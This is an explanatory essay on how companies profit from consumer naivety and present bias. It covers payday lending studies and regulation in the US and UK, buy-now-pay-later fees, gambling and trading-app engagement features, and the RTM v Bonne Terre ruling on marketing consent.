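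*Algorithmic Harm in Consumer Markets*, by Bar-Gill, Sunstein and Talgam-Cohen, concludes that treating customers differently is generally beneficial when they are well informed and rational, and often harmful when they are not. Bar-Gill and Sunstein develop the argument at book length in *Algorithmic Harm* (2025). Even when the practice is beneficial overall, customers may not gain from it. In the table, personalized pricing lets the lukewarm buyer make a worthwhile purchase, but the seller keeps the whole gain, and the keen buyer loses a $30 bargain. Informed buyers gain more clearly from personalized recommendations. Bar-Gill and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that tells people with diabetes or heart disease about products suited to their condition. The same kind of targeting could direct pointless insurance policies to the people most likely to overrate them.

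Sellers face limits. Bar-Gill notes that customers who pay low prices can resell to those who would pay high ones, and that people resent paying more than their neighbours. Sellers also cannot all inflate demand at once, because customers have only so much money, although credit loosens that limit.

### Protection that companies can undo

People sometimes learn from being exploited, and they may learn faster if a company takes too much from them. *The Depth and Reach of Exploitation* (Balzer and Young, 2026) models this possibility. Each consumer sees a company's contracts and decides whether to put time and effort into working out how they themselves will really behave. The effort is worthwhile if the loss it prevents outweighs it. The company therefore has to choose between taking a lot from each naive consumer (depth) and keeping many consumers naive (reach).

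In a simple case of the model, the effort costs each consumer somewhere between $0 and $100, spread evenly, and the company's extra profit from a naive consumer rises in proportion to that consumer's loss, *x*. The company maximizes

*(share who stay naive) × (loss per naive consumer) = (1 − x/100) × x*

which is highest at *x* = $50. Half of the consumers work the contract out, and the other half lose $50 each. If nobody could learn, the company would take the full $100 from every naive consumer. The threat of learning therefore protects even the people who never learn.

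Suppose a regulator introduces a cooling-off period, which lets people cancel soon after signing, and a quarter of those who hadn't studied the contract use it to escape the loss. Consumers now have less reason to study the contract, because the rule may protect them anyway. The company can therefore raise the loss to about $67 without making any more people study it. Then 37.5% of consumers lose $67 each, an average of $25 across all consumers. The average was the same before the rule, when 50% lost $50 each. The rule lowers the average loss only if it protects more than half of those who didn't study the contract, because the company can't raise the loss above $100. Balzer and Young find that, with different production costs, such a rule can leave consumers worse off until it protects about 53%.

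Education can backfire for a related reason. If it mainly helps people who would have understood the contract fairly easily anyway, those who remain naive are the ones least likely to learn, and the company can take more from them. Education that most helps the people who find contracts hardest has the opposite effect, and in the model it always improves consumer welfare. Competition can also increase the loss per naive consumer, because a company that offered a less exploitative contract would look less attractive to naive consumers and lose them to a rival.

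These results show what can happen, but the paper has no data on how often it does. The model also assumes that consumers correctly judge, before examining a contract, how much they would gain from examining it. Balzer and Young defend this as shorthand for learning through experience or advice, citing an experiment in which people became less naive after observing their own behaviour. They also cite research on subscriptions, where each charge is so small that many people never find it worth checking. A company that sells many low-priced items may therefore face little of this restraint.

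In the model, the company also can't observe who would find a contract hard to work out. Software that could predict this would remove much of the protection. In the simple case above, a company that knew each person's effort cost could keep that person's loss just below it. Nobody would then think the effort worthwhile, and the average loss from the contract would double from $25 to $50.

### Telling bias from need and taste

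Much of this theory depends on distinguishing present bias from a temporary shortage of cash, which is hard to do from observed behaviour. Suppose a second jacket shopper has no present bias but has rent to pay this week. Paying for the jacket now would cause this shopper 120 units of pain, while paying after payday would cause 90. Like the present-biased shopper, this one refuses to pay today and agrees to pay next month, so the retailer's records look the same for both. But for the second shopper, the deferred purchase is worth +10 whether judged at the till or a month ahead, so it conflicts with no plan.

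*Naïveté-Based Discrimination* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2017) shows that the reason for a customer's behaviour can matter a lot. In its example, some customers of a bank with no competitors overdraw by $2 more than the others at any given fee. The bank learns who they are and can offer them different terms.

If these customers overdraw because they value the convenience, the bank does best to drop the overdraft fee and charge them more for the account. They then overdraw as much as they like and total welfare rises, although the bank may take more of their money. If they overdraw by mistake, they don't expect to need overdrafts and won't pay more for the account, so the bank can profit only by raising the overdraft fee. When a quarter of customers are naive, the most profitable fee the bank can charge everyone is $0.50 per dollar overdrawn, and each naive customer ends up $1 worse off than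 with no account. Once the bank can identify the naive customers, it charges them the maximum of $2 per dollar, and each ends up $4 worse off. Average welfare per customer, including the bank's profit, falls from about $4.88 to $4.50.

Identifying naive customers can even raise total welfare. In the paper's mobile-phone example, sophisticated customers cut short useful calls to avoid charges for extra minutes. A company that recognizes sophisticated customers can drop those charges for them and keep charging the naive. This raises total welfare, although naive customers still pay for their mistakes. Heidhues and Kőszegi acknowledge that direct evidence of companies targeting naivety is limited, but argue that companies probably do it because they have the data and the incentive.

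Circumstances can also change between the plan and the purchase. In a review for the think tank CEME, *‘Algorithmic Harm’ by Oren Bar-Gill and Cass Sunstein*, Akin Akinbusoye objects that the book divides consumers into sophisticated and unsophisticated without accounting for emergencies and sudden changes in income. A family whose boiler breaks will borrow more than it planned, however well its members know themselves.

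Researchers can partly separate these explanations by comparing people's predictions with what happens, as the gym study did. Unexpected expenses such as boiler repairs come at random, so if people's forecasts are sound, months that turn out worse than predicted should roughly balance those that turn out better across a large group. A consistent error in one direction suggests naivety, or at least overconfidence of some kind. Estimates of how naive people are vary. Heidhues and Kőszegi's 2010 paper cites calculations in which payday borrowers' behaviour fits only partial naivety, while Balzer and Young cite later work in which only the least experienced quarter underestimated their future borrowing.

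The shopper's decision also depends on the size of β. At 0.7 the jacket shopper accepts deferred payment, but at 0.9 the purchase is worth 100 − 108 = −8 and the shopper declines. Sellers have the data to study such questions, but Bar-Gill points out that they have little incentive to separate the mistaken part of a customer's willingness to pay from the rest.

### Whose preferences count?

Suppose a researcher could establish that the jacket shopper has a β of 0.7. The shopper values the purchase at −14 a month ahead and +16 at the till. Calling the purchase harmful means giving priority to the earlier judgement.

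In their 2010 paper, Heidhues and Kőszegi judge a person's welfare by their long-run preferences, as much of the research on present bias does. Their argument, taken from Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin, is roughly that the view a person holds most of the time should count. Each week, the person wants special treatment for that week alone. In all the earlier weeks, they agree on how much that week should count, and they disagree only while living through it. Heidhues and Kőszegi also note research that treats the pull of immediate gratification as a kind of error that does not reflect what is good for the person.

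Other economists reject this reasoning. Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman argue that a conflict between two preferences does not show which one is mistaken. People may overrate pleasure at the till, but they may also underrate it when planning a month ahead, and strict plans are easy to make when they don't have to be carried out until later. Robert Sugden objects to the search for a person's "true" preferences altogether. He thinks economists should value people's opportunities to act on whatever preferences they turn out to have. On either view, a shopper who defers payment is using an option the retailer has given them.

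People's behaviour gives some support to the critics. If people wanted to stick to their plans, they might be expected to shop for products that hold them to those plans. Laibson (2018), in *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, observes that employers and other private institutions use many rules that force self-control on people, such as compulsory retirement benefits, but do not advertise them. That may mean people don't want to be bound. But people who don't foresee their own lapses in self-control would see no need for such rules either, so the lack of advertising fits both views.

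Always holding people to their plans also has a practical problem. Heidhues and Kőszegi note that binding borrowers to a fixed repayment schedule works badly when their finances may change unexpectedly. The dispute over payday lending raises the same concern. Allcott, Kim and colleagues (2020) write in *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?* that restricting loans hurts borrowers who choose well, but people with self-control problems may be borrowing too much.

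Some cases can be settled without choosing between the selves. The customer who took the credit card was wrong about what it would cost, and would probably have refused it at the time if shown the eventual bill. In the 2010 model, the naive and sophisticated borrowers both repay $100 in month 1, but the naive borrower repays $43 more in month 2, so once the loan is spent, the later selves are worse off as well. The jacket is a harder case because the shopper knows the price and the date of payment, wants the jacket on the day, and objects only before and afterwards.

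## Does high-cost credit harm the people who choose it?

People who borrow at very high interest rates are usually paying for something harder to give up than the shopper's jacket. In a survey by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK regulator of financial firms, borrowers most often said they needed the money for living expenses, followed by bills. Such a loan might get a household out of trouble or lead it into further debt, and economists have measured both outcomes.

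### What a payday loan costs

A payday loan is a small loan that usally falls due on the borrower's next payday. According to the CFPB's *What are the costs and fees for a payday loan?*, US lenders charge between $10 and $30 for every $100 borrowed, and $15 is common. At $15 per $100, borrowing $300 for two weeks costs $45. A year contains about 26.1 two-week periods, so the annual rate is 15% × 26.1, or about 391%.

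The annual rate is a poor guide to the cost of a single loan. A borrower who pays $45 to avoid two bounced payments, each of which would incur a $30 bank fee, saves $15. The rate matters more if the borrower renews, which means paying only the fee on the due date and owing the $300 for another two weeks. At the end of the fifth renewal, twelve weeks after taking the loan, the borrower has paid six fees totalling $270 and still owes the original $300. Interest on a credit card at 30% a year would have been about $21 over the same period.

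Most borrowers do borrow again. At the large lender that Allcott and colleagues studied in *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?*, 80% of loans in 2017 were followed by another within eight weeks. Of these repeat loans, 68% were for exactly the same amount as the previous loan. Indiana, where they ran their experiment, forbids renewals but lets people repay a loan and immediately take out another, which costs the same as a renewal.

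Some borrowers have a cheaper option and don't use it. Fox Business' *Payday loan borrowers charged steep rollover fees despite consumer protections* cites a CFPB estimate that renewing a $300 loan for four months costs $360. With an extended payment plan, which 16 states require lenders to offer, the borrower would pay a single $45 fee.

Small loans are expensive to run, so a high price does not prove that lenders are exploiting borrowers. Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that lenders' pre-tax profits were less than 9% of their fees. The case against payday loans depends more on whether borrowers understand how long they will be paying.

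### Do borrowers expect to come back?

In early 2019, Allcott and colleagues surveyed customers at 41 Indiana payday loan stores. The 1,205 borrowers in the main analysis estimated their chance of taking another payday loan within eight weeks, and the researchers checked these estimates against a state database that records every such loan. On average, borrowers predicted a 70% chance, and 74% of the group that received no reward for staying out of debt borrowed again.

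The researchers had also asked 103 academics, regulators and other specialists, who on average expected borrowers to underestimate their chance of borrowing again by 30 percentage points. Borrowers were therefore much less naive than the specialists believed. The specialists' estimate was closer for newer customers, since borrowers who had taken three or fewer loans from the lender in the previous six months, about a quarter of the sample, underestimated their chance by 20 points.

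Expecting to borrow again is not the same as wanting to. To separate the two, the researchers offered a reward of $100 for taking no payday loan in the next eight weeks, and found out how much guaranteed money people would accept in its place. Borrowers thought the reward would cut their chance of borrowing from 70% to 50%. To someone whose present and future wishes agree, it would be worth about $40:

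*30% × $100 + 20% × $50 = $40*

The first term covers the 30% chance that the person would stay out of debt even without the reward. The second covers the 20% chance that the reward changes the person's behaviour. In that case, losing the loan offsets about half of the $100's value on average.

Borrowers valued the reward at $52, which included an extra $12 for a push to avoid loans they expected to want later. People who know they have present bias behave this way. The $12 probably understates how much they wanted the push, because they disliked risk and the reward was a gamble. When asked directly, 54% said they would "very much" like more motivation to avoid payday debt, and only 10% said they would not like it at all. But they tended to think a legal limit on repeat borrowing would be bad for them, perhaps because they might need the money.

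The reward lowered borrowing by about 4 percentage points, far less than the 20 that people had predicted. Borrowers claimed only 44% of the $100 gift cards, so many may have forgotten about the reward.

An earlier experiment suggests that better information changes some decisions. For Bertrand and Morse's *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing* (2009), a national chain of payday lenders printed short messages on the envelopes holding borrowers' cash. J-PAL's *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases, and Payday Borrowing in the United States* reports that a message adding up the dollar fees from renewing a loan over time cut borrowing per pay cycle by $55 (23%). A message comparing annual rates with those of other kinds of credit cut it by $38 (16%), and one showing how long people typically take to repay cut it by $28 (12%). The dollar message also reduced the number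 of people taking out further loans by 11% over four months.

Borrowers could have worked out the information in the most effective message by multiplication, so some of them had evidently not been thinking about the total. Most borrowers who saw the message still went on borrowing. Credit Slips' *Disclosure 2.5* (2013) points out the serious limit that lenders did not change their own behaviour during the experiment. A lender with a spending optimizer could test responses to the message on the envelope until borrowing recovered.

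### People who got a loan and people who just missed one

Borrowers' forecasts can't show whether the loans left them better off. Comparing borrowers with non-borrowers can't show this either, because people who seek payday loans are often already in financial trouble. The FCA found that 53% of applicants had missed a payment on another debt in the month they applied.

Gathergood, Guttman-Kenney and Hunt (2018), in *How Do Payday Loans Affect Borrowers?*, avoided this problem by using data on 735,192 people in the UK who applied for their first payday loan in 2012 or 2013. Each lender gave applicants a credit score and rejected those below a threshold that applicants did not know. People just above and just below the threshold were nearly alike, but those just above were 45 percentage points more likely to get a loan within a week. Dividing any later gap between the two groups by 0.45 gives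 the effect of the loan. For example, a gap of 14 percentage points in the share who missed payments would mean the loan raised the risk of missing payments by about 31 percentage points.

| Outcome for people near the threshold | First six months | Next six months |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a payment on other credit | No clear change | +31 points |
| Exceeded an overdraft limit | +12 points | +13 points |
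| New applications for other credit | +0.59 per person | No clear change |

In the first two or three months, borrowers became slightly less likely to miss payments or have similar problems. Their position then worsened sharply and stayed worse for the rest of the year. They also went on to apply for more credit cards and personal loans, so the loans did not replace other borrowing in the way defenders of payday lending often suggest. Either one approval encouraged borrowers to apply for more credit or other lenders approached them, but the data don't show which.

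The estimates apply only to people who barely qualified for a loan. Borrowers with better scores seemed to suffer less, although that comparison relies on a weaker method. Gathergood and colleagues also note that borrowing in an emergency can be worthwhile even if it causes considerable trouble later, and credit records don't show what the loan paid for.

Studies in the United States agree much less. Gathergood and colleagues summarize studies linking access to payday loans with missed bills, delayed medical care, greater use of food stamps and more bankruptcies. Other studies found that the loans helped people cope with natural disasters and financial emergencies. One study of military personnel found that job performance declined with access to the loans, while another found no effect. Two studies found no significant change in credit scores. After some states banned the loans, people bounced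 more checks, used expensive overdrafts or missed payments.

The studies probably disagree partly because they compare different groups of people. Most of the US studies compare places where payday loans are legal with places where they are not, so they average over careful borrowers, desperate ones and people who never borrow. The UK study isolates the riskiest customers lenders would accept. A loan could easily harm those customers but help a household that has a sound income and needs to repair its car.

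### What a model says about bans

Allcott and colleagues used their results to estimate borrowers' present bias (β between 0.74 and 0.83) and built a model of borrowing and repayment around it. In their main simulations, present-biased borrowers still got 89% to 96% of the benefit that an unbiased borrower would get from payday loans, so a ban made them worse off. A limit on repeat borrowing often made them better off because it pushed them to repay sooner, as they had wanted to. When the researchers assumed that borrowers' circumstances varied more from one payday to the next, this limit also did harm.

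These results soften the conclusion of Heidhues and Kőszegi's 2010 model, in which a tiny error in self-knowledge could cause a large loss. Nothing unexpected happens in that model, so a naive borrower who finds delay tempting will always delay. In the Indiana model, wages and expenses vary, and even a naive borrower eventually has a good fortnight and repays. Indiana lenders charged the maximum that state law allowed, and the model takes that price as given and includes no lender who designs penalties around the borrower's mistakes.

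The model measures welfare by borrowers' long-run preferences and assumes that their only errors are present bias and wrong forecasts. It also assumes that existing protections remain, so its results don't support removing them. The UK results are hard to reconcile with the model's favourable conclusion about access to loans, but they come from first-time applicants, and in Indiana it was inexperienced borrowers who misjudged what would happen.

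### The UK caps the price

Since 2 January 2015, the UK has limited what lenders can charge for high-cost short-term credit. Interest and fees are capped at 0.8% of the loan per day, default fees at £15, and total charges at the amount borrowed. The table applies these limits to a loan of 300, in dollars or pounds, on which the borrower repays the principal only at the end.

| Time in debt | US fee of $15 per $100 every two weeks | Most a UK lender may charge, without default fees |
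|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | $45 | £33.60 |
| 12 weeks | $270 | £201.60 |
| 24 weeks | $540 | £300 |

The daily limit slightly reduces the cost of a short loan, but the total limit matters more to a borrower who struggles to repay, because the lender earns nothing from further delay after 125 days.

The FCA's *High-cost credit* (2017) reviewed the results and found that the typical cost of a loan had fallen from over £100 to about £60, saving 760,000 borrowers around £150 million a year. An accompanying FCA summary put default rates in 2016 at about a third of their 2014 level. The debt charity StepChange found that the share of its clients with such loans fell from 23.4% in 2013 to 16.3% in 2016.

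Lenders also turned more people away. The FCA found little sign that those people turned to illegal lenders or other expensive credit, though about a quarter borrowed informally, for example from friends or family. In a survey, 63% of rejected applicants said the refusal was for the best. They may have said so because they could no longer change the decision, but 30% of those who got a loan said they regretted it.

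The cap does not account for all of the improvement. The FCA had introduced other rules in 2014, including limits on renewals and closer attention to whether borrowers could afford their loans, and lending collapsed that year, before the cap began. The review did not separate the effects of the cap from those of the other rules.

First-time borrowers were still more likely than their credit histories would predict to miss payments or have other credit problems in the months after borrowing, and this added risk was about the same just after the cap as just before it. The FCA concluded that the price of the loan was probably not the main cause; borrowers still have to repay a cheaper loan from their next pay packet.

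Lenders also adapted. StepChange's *The impact of the FCA rules on the payday loan industry* describes a shift from one-month loans to instalment loans of three to six months, which have smaller payments but accrue interest for longer. Citizens Advice's *Payday loans after the cap* found that many lenders were still not properly checking whether people could afford to repay.

### The US writes a rule and takes most of it back

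The CFPB took a different approach in its 2017 payday rule, which required lenders to assess whether borrowers could repay and included a 30-day break after a third consecutive loan. Lenders would also need fresh permission to try to withdraw money from a borrower's account after two failed attempts in a row.

Under new leadership, the CFPB rescinded the ability-to-repay part in 2020, before lenders had to comply with it, arguing that it would reduce access to credit. It also rescinded the 30-day break, although this resembled the one extra restriction that helped borrowers in Allcott and colleagues' model. There are no US results to compare with the UK's, because the main provisions never operated.

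The collection provisions survived a court challenge and were due to take effect on 30 March 2025. On 28 March, the CFPB announced that it would not prioritize enforcing them (ABA Banking Journal, *CFPB will not enforce small-dollar rule*, 2025). In July 2026, the agency published a plan to propose a rule reconsidering what remains (National Law Review, *CFPB's 2026 Regulatory Agenda Tees Up Long-Awaited NPRM to Reconsider Payday Lending*, 2026).

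Even full enforcement would have little effect on system C, the lending app that makes an offer when it predicts that an account will run short. The app can monitor the account and collect after wages arrive, so its withdrawals would seldom fail.

### Buy now, pay later

The option to defer payment changed the jacket shopper's decision from no to yes, and buy-now-pay-later lenders offer that option at the checkout. They typically split a purchase into a few instalments and charge no interest to customers who pay on time, so the annual rate may be zero.

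Late fees can quickly make buy-now-pay-later credit expensive. PYMNTS's *New York Regulator Proposes Licensing Rules for BNPL Lenders* (2026) reports a July proposal to cap these fees at $8. Suppose a shopper splits a $100 purchase into four payments and makes one of them two weeks late. An $8 fee on that $25 payment is 32%, more than double the 15% that the payday lender charges for two weeks, though the sum is small. A shopper can also go overdrawn by paying every instalment on time, and the lender's records would not include that cost.

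US federal regulators have moved to withdraw protections for users of buy now, pay later loans. A CFPB rule that took effect in July 2024 gave these users some of the rights of credit card holders, such as disputing a charge. PYMNTS's *Pay Later Economy Gets Regulatory Reprieve as CFPB Moves to Rescind BNPL* reports that the agency told a court in March 2025 that it intended to revoke the rule. The UK, by contrast, chose to bring the sector under FCA regulation from July 2026, with checks on whether customers can afford to repay.

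### The same offer to two borrowers

Lenders were automating lending decisions well before language models. By 2013, borrowers applied online for around 80% of UK payday loans and could have the money within minutes. Gathergood and colleagues explain that the lenders' credit scores reflected the expected profit on a loan as well as the risk of default.

Lenders can profit from borrowers who are likely to default. Before the UK price cap, lenders earned around half of their revenue from interest and charges on late or defaulted loans. By 2017 the share had fallen to between 20% and 25%. Software trained to raise revenue before the cap could have learned to favour people who would struggle to repay but eventually pay something. A price cap therefore affects which borrowers such software learns to favour, as well as what they pay.

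Suppose system C offers a $300 loan to each of two people whose rent payments are about to bounce, and that a bounced payment would cost each of them $80 in bank and landlord charges.

| | Repays on payday | Renews five times |
|---|---|---|
| Charges avoided | $80 | $80 |
| Loan fees paid | $45 | $270 |
| Net result | $35 better off | $190 worse off |
| Successes if the app counts each renewal as a loan | 1 | 6 |

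If every customer resembled one of these two, the offer would help customers on average only if fewer than about 16 in 100 renewed. The lender's revenue rises with each customer who renews. A forecast that both accounts will run short does not distinguish between the two people, but the lender has other data that might, such as how often each has borrowed before and how quickly they repaid.

Both people accepted the same truthful offer, so we can't tell from their consent which of them, if either, the lender exploited. The second may have foreseen the renewals, as most experienced borrowers in Indiana did, and still wanted help stopping. Refusing that person a loan isn't obviously kinder, since their rent payment would bounce. But a lender that can predict the renewals could offer a payment plan at the start. If it instead uses the prediction to send more offers, it is profiting from a difficulty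 it has identified.

The borrowers in Indiana had walked into a store, and those in the UK study had applied for a loan. Allcott and colleagues' model also takes as given when people need money. System C approaches people at times it selects, so some of its customers might otherwise have asked a relative, delayed a bill or spent less that week. A randomized trial of its offers could miss much of the harm if it stopped after six months, because at that point the UK borrowers had not yet begun to miss more payments on their other debts.

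## What does gambling show about products tuned to keep people paying?

Gamblers lose money on average, so a gambling company's revenue depends on how often people bet, how much they stake and how soon they come back. Gambling companies were adjusting their products to increase all three long before they had machine learning, and psychologists have tested many of the features they use.

### Inside a slot machine

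A slot machine pays out at random, so any spin could win. Psychologists call this *variable-ratio reinforcement*, meaning that a reward follows an unpredictable number of actions. In the 1950s Charles Ferster and B. F. Skinner found that pigeons on such a schedule pecked fast and steadily. Animals used to unpredictable rewards also tend to persist longer once the rewards stop. A player used to long losing runs would take longer to notice that a machine had stopped paying than one who had won on every spin. This helps explain why people keep playing, but not why only some of them get into trouble.

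A *near miss* is a loss that looks almost like a win, such as a reel that stops one place short of the matching symbol. Luke Clark and colleagues tested near misses on a two-reel game in *Gambling near-misses enhance motivation to gamble and recruit win-related brain circuitry* (2009). Players said near misses were less pleasant than other losses but increased their desire to keep playing, provided they had picked the symbol themselves. That desire may not lead to longer play. For *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* (2020), Pisklak, Yong and Spetch reviewed decades of research and ran their own experiments on pigeons and people, and found little support for the belief that near misses prolong play.

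The evidence is firmer for *losses disguised as wins*. On a modern machine, a player can bet 5p on each of 20 lines, win 30p on one of them and see flashing lights despite losing 70p overall. Mike Dixon and colleagues (2010) found that players' sweat response to such spins was closer to their response to a real win than to an ordinary loss. In a later experiment, players who heard winning sounds on these spins overestimated how often they had won, while those who heard a losing sound were more accurate. UK rules have banned celebratory effects on such spins in online slots since October 2021.

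The effect of speed is mostly arithmetic:

*expected loss per hour = stake × bets per hour × house edge*

The house edge is the share of each stake that the company keeps on average. At £1 a spin and an edge of 5%, a game that takes 2.5 seconds, the UK's minimum for online slots, allows 1,440 spins an hour and costs the player £72 on average. At five seconds a spin, the hourly cost is £36. Faster play costs more unless people bet less or stop sooner.

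These features work the same way on everyone who plays. Online, a company can also vary what each person gets, most simply by changing the bonus.

### Bonuses and VIP schemes

A betting bonus usually comes with conditions. Suppose a casino gives a customer £10 but requires bets worth 50 times that amount before any withdrawal. If the casino keeps an average of 5% of each bet, someone who completes the £500 of bets loses £25 on average, more than the bonus was worth. Since January 2026, the UK has capped the requirement at ten times the bonus, which would reduce the average loss in this example to £5.

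A bonus also gives customers a reason to open the app. Researchers at Central Queensland University tested this by randomly assigning regular Australian bettors either to opt out of bookmakers' direct messages or to keep receiving them. Over the next two weeks, those who opted out bet less and reported fewer harms. The experiment is the closest available test of system D, the app that sends a bonus when it predicts that a customer will stop, although not all the bookmakers' messages went to people who were about to leave.

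VIP schemes offer the biggest customers larger bonuses, cashback, event tickets and sometimes a personal account manager. Companies choose members largely by how much they deposit or lose. One UK operator took 83% of its deposits from the 2% of customers in its VIP scheme, according to a Gambling Commission document reported by the Guardian in 2020.

### How much money comes from people with gambling problems?

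Deposits show who spends the most, but high spending alone doesn't identify problem gamblers, because some heavy spenders are rich. To estimate the share of spending that comes from problem gamblers, researchers usually combine a spending survey with a screening questionnaire. The most common questionnaire, the Problem Gambling Severity Index, has nine questions, including whether people bet more than they can afford to lose and whether they go back to try to recover their losses. Each answer scores 0 to 3, and a total of 8 or more indicates problem gambling.

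Australia's Productivity Commission estimated in 2010 that problem gamblers accounted for around 40% of spending on gaming machines, with a plausible range of about 20% to 60%. A House of Lords committee reported in 2020 that the UK gambling industry made 60% of its profits from the 5% of gamblers who had problems or were at risk of them. The UK figure covers a wider group and more kinds of gambling, so the two aren't directly comparable.

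Both also depend on gamblers' memory of what they spent, which is poor, and surveys miss some of the heaviest gamblers. The exact share is therefore uncertain, but even the lower estimates mean that software rewarded for revenue will learn a great deal from the behaviour of people who are losing control.

### What legal sports betting did to household finances

In 2018 the US Supreme Court struck down a federal law that had stopped most states from allowing sports betting. States then legalized it at different times, so economists can compare the change in people's finances after legalization with the change over the same period in states that had not yet legalized it. This method, called *difference-in-differences*, removes the effect of national trends such as inflation. It can still mislead if finances in the states that legalized early would have worsened relative to other states anyway.

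*The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling* (Hollenbeck, Larsen and Proserpio, 2024) applied it to credit records. The published version separates the effect of any legal betting from the effect of adding online betting where people could already bet in person.

| Change in the law | Average change in credit score |
|---|---|
| Any legal sports betting | −0.7 points |
| Online betting added to in-person betting | about −12 points |

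Bankruptcies, debts in collection and late payments on credit cards and car loans rose too. Front Office Sports reported that, in the 2024 draft, the likelihood of bankruptcy was as much as 25–30% higher about four years after online betting became legal. Bankruptcy is rare. If 20 in every 10,000 adults would otherwise have filed in a year, an increase of that size would add five or six.

The Regulatory Review's *The Consequences of America's Big Bet on Sports Gambling* points out that the study covers all adults in its sample, including those who never bet. The 12-point drop, on a scale from 300 to 850, is therefore an average across bettors and non-bettors. A survey quoted in Hollenbeck's slides for the Minnesota Senate (2025) found that 19% of Americans use sports betting apps. If only they were affected, their scores would have had to fall by about 63 points on average (12 ÷ 0.19), which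 is a very large drop for a group that includes many casual bettors. Some of the damage may fall on spouses who share debts, but the estimate may also include something other than betting, so the direction of the result is easier to believe than its size.

Baker, Balthrop and colleagues (2025), in *Gambling Away Stability*, followed the bank and card transactions of 230,000 households, of which 7.65% placed an online bet at some point. Among bettors, 28.4% had bought cryptocurrency, compared with 13.1% of non-bettors. Comparing the two groups directly would therefore confuse the effects of betting with those of a general taste for risk, so the researchers used the timing of legalization to separate them.

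Baker and colleagues found that each $1 of betting reduced net financial investment by about $1. People did not cut back on other gambling or on ordinary spending to pay for their bets, so the money came out of savings. That lowers financial wellbeing even if nobody goes into debt. Among households already short of money, they also found more credit card debt and more frequent overdrafts. The summary of the paper's 2026 version focuses on frequent bettors and households with low savings, and does not mention card debt or overdrafts.

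In Kenya, where people bet by phone, *Gamblers Learn from Experience* (2020) found no evidence that more betting led to more debt. It used records of mobile savings and loans, and looked for influences that changed how much people bet without otherwise affecting their borrowing. It also found that people bet less after poor results. The findings on debt differ from the American ones, but the two are compatible if bettors draw on savings first and borrow only when those run out. The difference may also reflect how easily people can borrow in each country.

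None of these studies isolates personalized marketing. Legalization brought apps, advertising, bonuses and easier betting at once, so the results measure their combined effect.

### Points and prizes in trading apps

Securities regulators have tested similar features one at a time. The Ontario Securities Commission's *Digital Engagement Practices in Retail Investing* (2022) put about 2,400 Canadians on a simulated trading platform. Those who earned points for buying and selling made 39% more trades than the control group, although the points were worth almost nothing. A list of the most traded shares raised trading in those shares by 14%.

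The FCA ran a larger experiment in 2024, with more than 9,000 people. Push notifications raised the number of trades by about 11%, and entry into a prize draw raised it by about 12%. Both also shifted people towards riskier investments.

Trading more tends to be expensive, though it is not harmful in itself. Barber and Odean's *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth* (2000) found that the US households that traded most earned 11.4% a year when the market returned 17.9%. In the regulators' experiments, people traded with pretend money for a short time, so real effects could be weaker, or stronger, since a real app can learn which notification works on which customer. Video games use the same kind of unpredictable reward in *loot boxes*, paid bundles of random items that the proposed Digital Fairness Act also addresses.

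### RTM v Bonne Terre: the customer who ticked the boxes

A British lawsuit shows what a betting company's software can learn about one person. The claimant, anonymised as RTM, opened an account with Sky Betting and Gaming (SBG) in April 2017. He gambled compulsively until the end of 2018 and had overcome the problem by early 2019. He then sued, arguing that SBG had unlawfully used his data to profile him and send him marketing, and that this made him gamble and lose more.

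SBG held around 500 behavioural data points on each customer, according to Computer Weekly's *High Court: Sky Betting 'parasitic' in targeting problem gambler*. Its marketing team used "propensity" models, which predict how likely a person is to respond, and fed customers' responses back into later campaigns. The models marked RTM as a high-value customer. SBG also had a system for suppressing marketing to people at risk, but RTM never triggered it. Its financial thresholds were too high for a man of his modest means to reach, even when he was spending all the money he could get.

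SBG's witnesses accepted that some of its most attractive customers might also be those most at risk. The software held good information about how much RTM gambled, and SBG had set a much higher threshold for treating that information as a warning than as a sales opportunity.

The deciding issue was consent, which UK law generally requires for marketing emails and which must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". RTM had clicked "accept and close" on a cookie notice when he joined. SBG's records showed that he opted in to marketing on 26 July 2017, and messages began two days later. In April 2018 he ticked boxes confirming that he had read and accepted new terms and a privacy notice, and kept his existing marketing preferences. RTM remembered none of this, and said he would have ticked the boxes to make the material go away.

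In January 2025 the High Court ruled for RTM. Mrs Justice Collins Rice held that valid consent required adequate proof that a person either really understood and wished to agree, or chose fully autonomously to go ahead without reading the details. She found that RTM's gambling problem had compromised his autonomy too much for him to consent in either way. She said the question was possibly "a fine balance", but found his consent "insufficiently freely given".

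The Court of Appeal reversed this on 21 April 2026 in *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor*. Lord Justice Warby held, and the other two judges agreed, that consent is objective. The company must show that the person did something that signalled agreement, such as ticking a box, and that the signal met the four legal criteria. The court looks at what the company told the person, how it offered the choice and their general relationship. It does not consider what the person was thinking, or whether a vulnerability impaired their decision.

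The main argument for this reading is that, under the High Court's test, a company with an excellent consent process could still break the law because one customer had an addiction it could not detect. The same would apply to a shop selling alcohol, or to a company whose customer had been forced to click by a blackmailer. Warby also noted that the law does not usually cancel unwise decisions by people who have the mental capacity to make them. Parliament should fill any gap left by gambling regulation.

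RTM's argument was about his own choices, but an objective test can't distinguish a customer who wants offers from one who craves them. The Court of Appeal accepted that SBG's box-ticking did not settle everything. Both SBG and the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, had suggested that consent might fail if a company knew or ought to have known of a customer's addiction. Warby went further than SBG had asked and rejected this too, because it would make consent depend on the company's state of mind.

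The court also found that SBG had not had a fair chance to answer the High Court's reasoning, which RTM had not proposed. It noted, as a correction, that SBG had built its profiles mainly from customers' transactions, not cookies. So refusing cookies would have done little to stop the marketing RTM complained about.

### What the ruling leaves open

Data protection law separately requires companies to use personal data fairly. Warby suggested that using it might be unfair if a company knew, or should have known, that something was overpowering a customer's will, and that a court could consider the gambling regulator's codes. He also suggested that a customer who tells the company about this might no longer be giving "unambiguous" consent.

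These remarks addressed arguments that nobody had made, so they do not bind later courts. RTM's own fairness claims are still undecided. They allege that SBG's privacy notices promised to rely on consent it did not have and failed to make SBG's purposes clear. He could win on both claims without any court deciding whether it is fair to market to someone whose data suggest an addiction.

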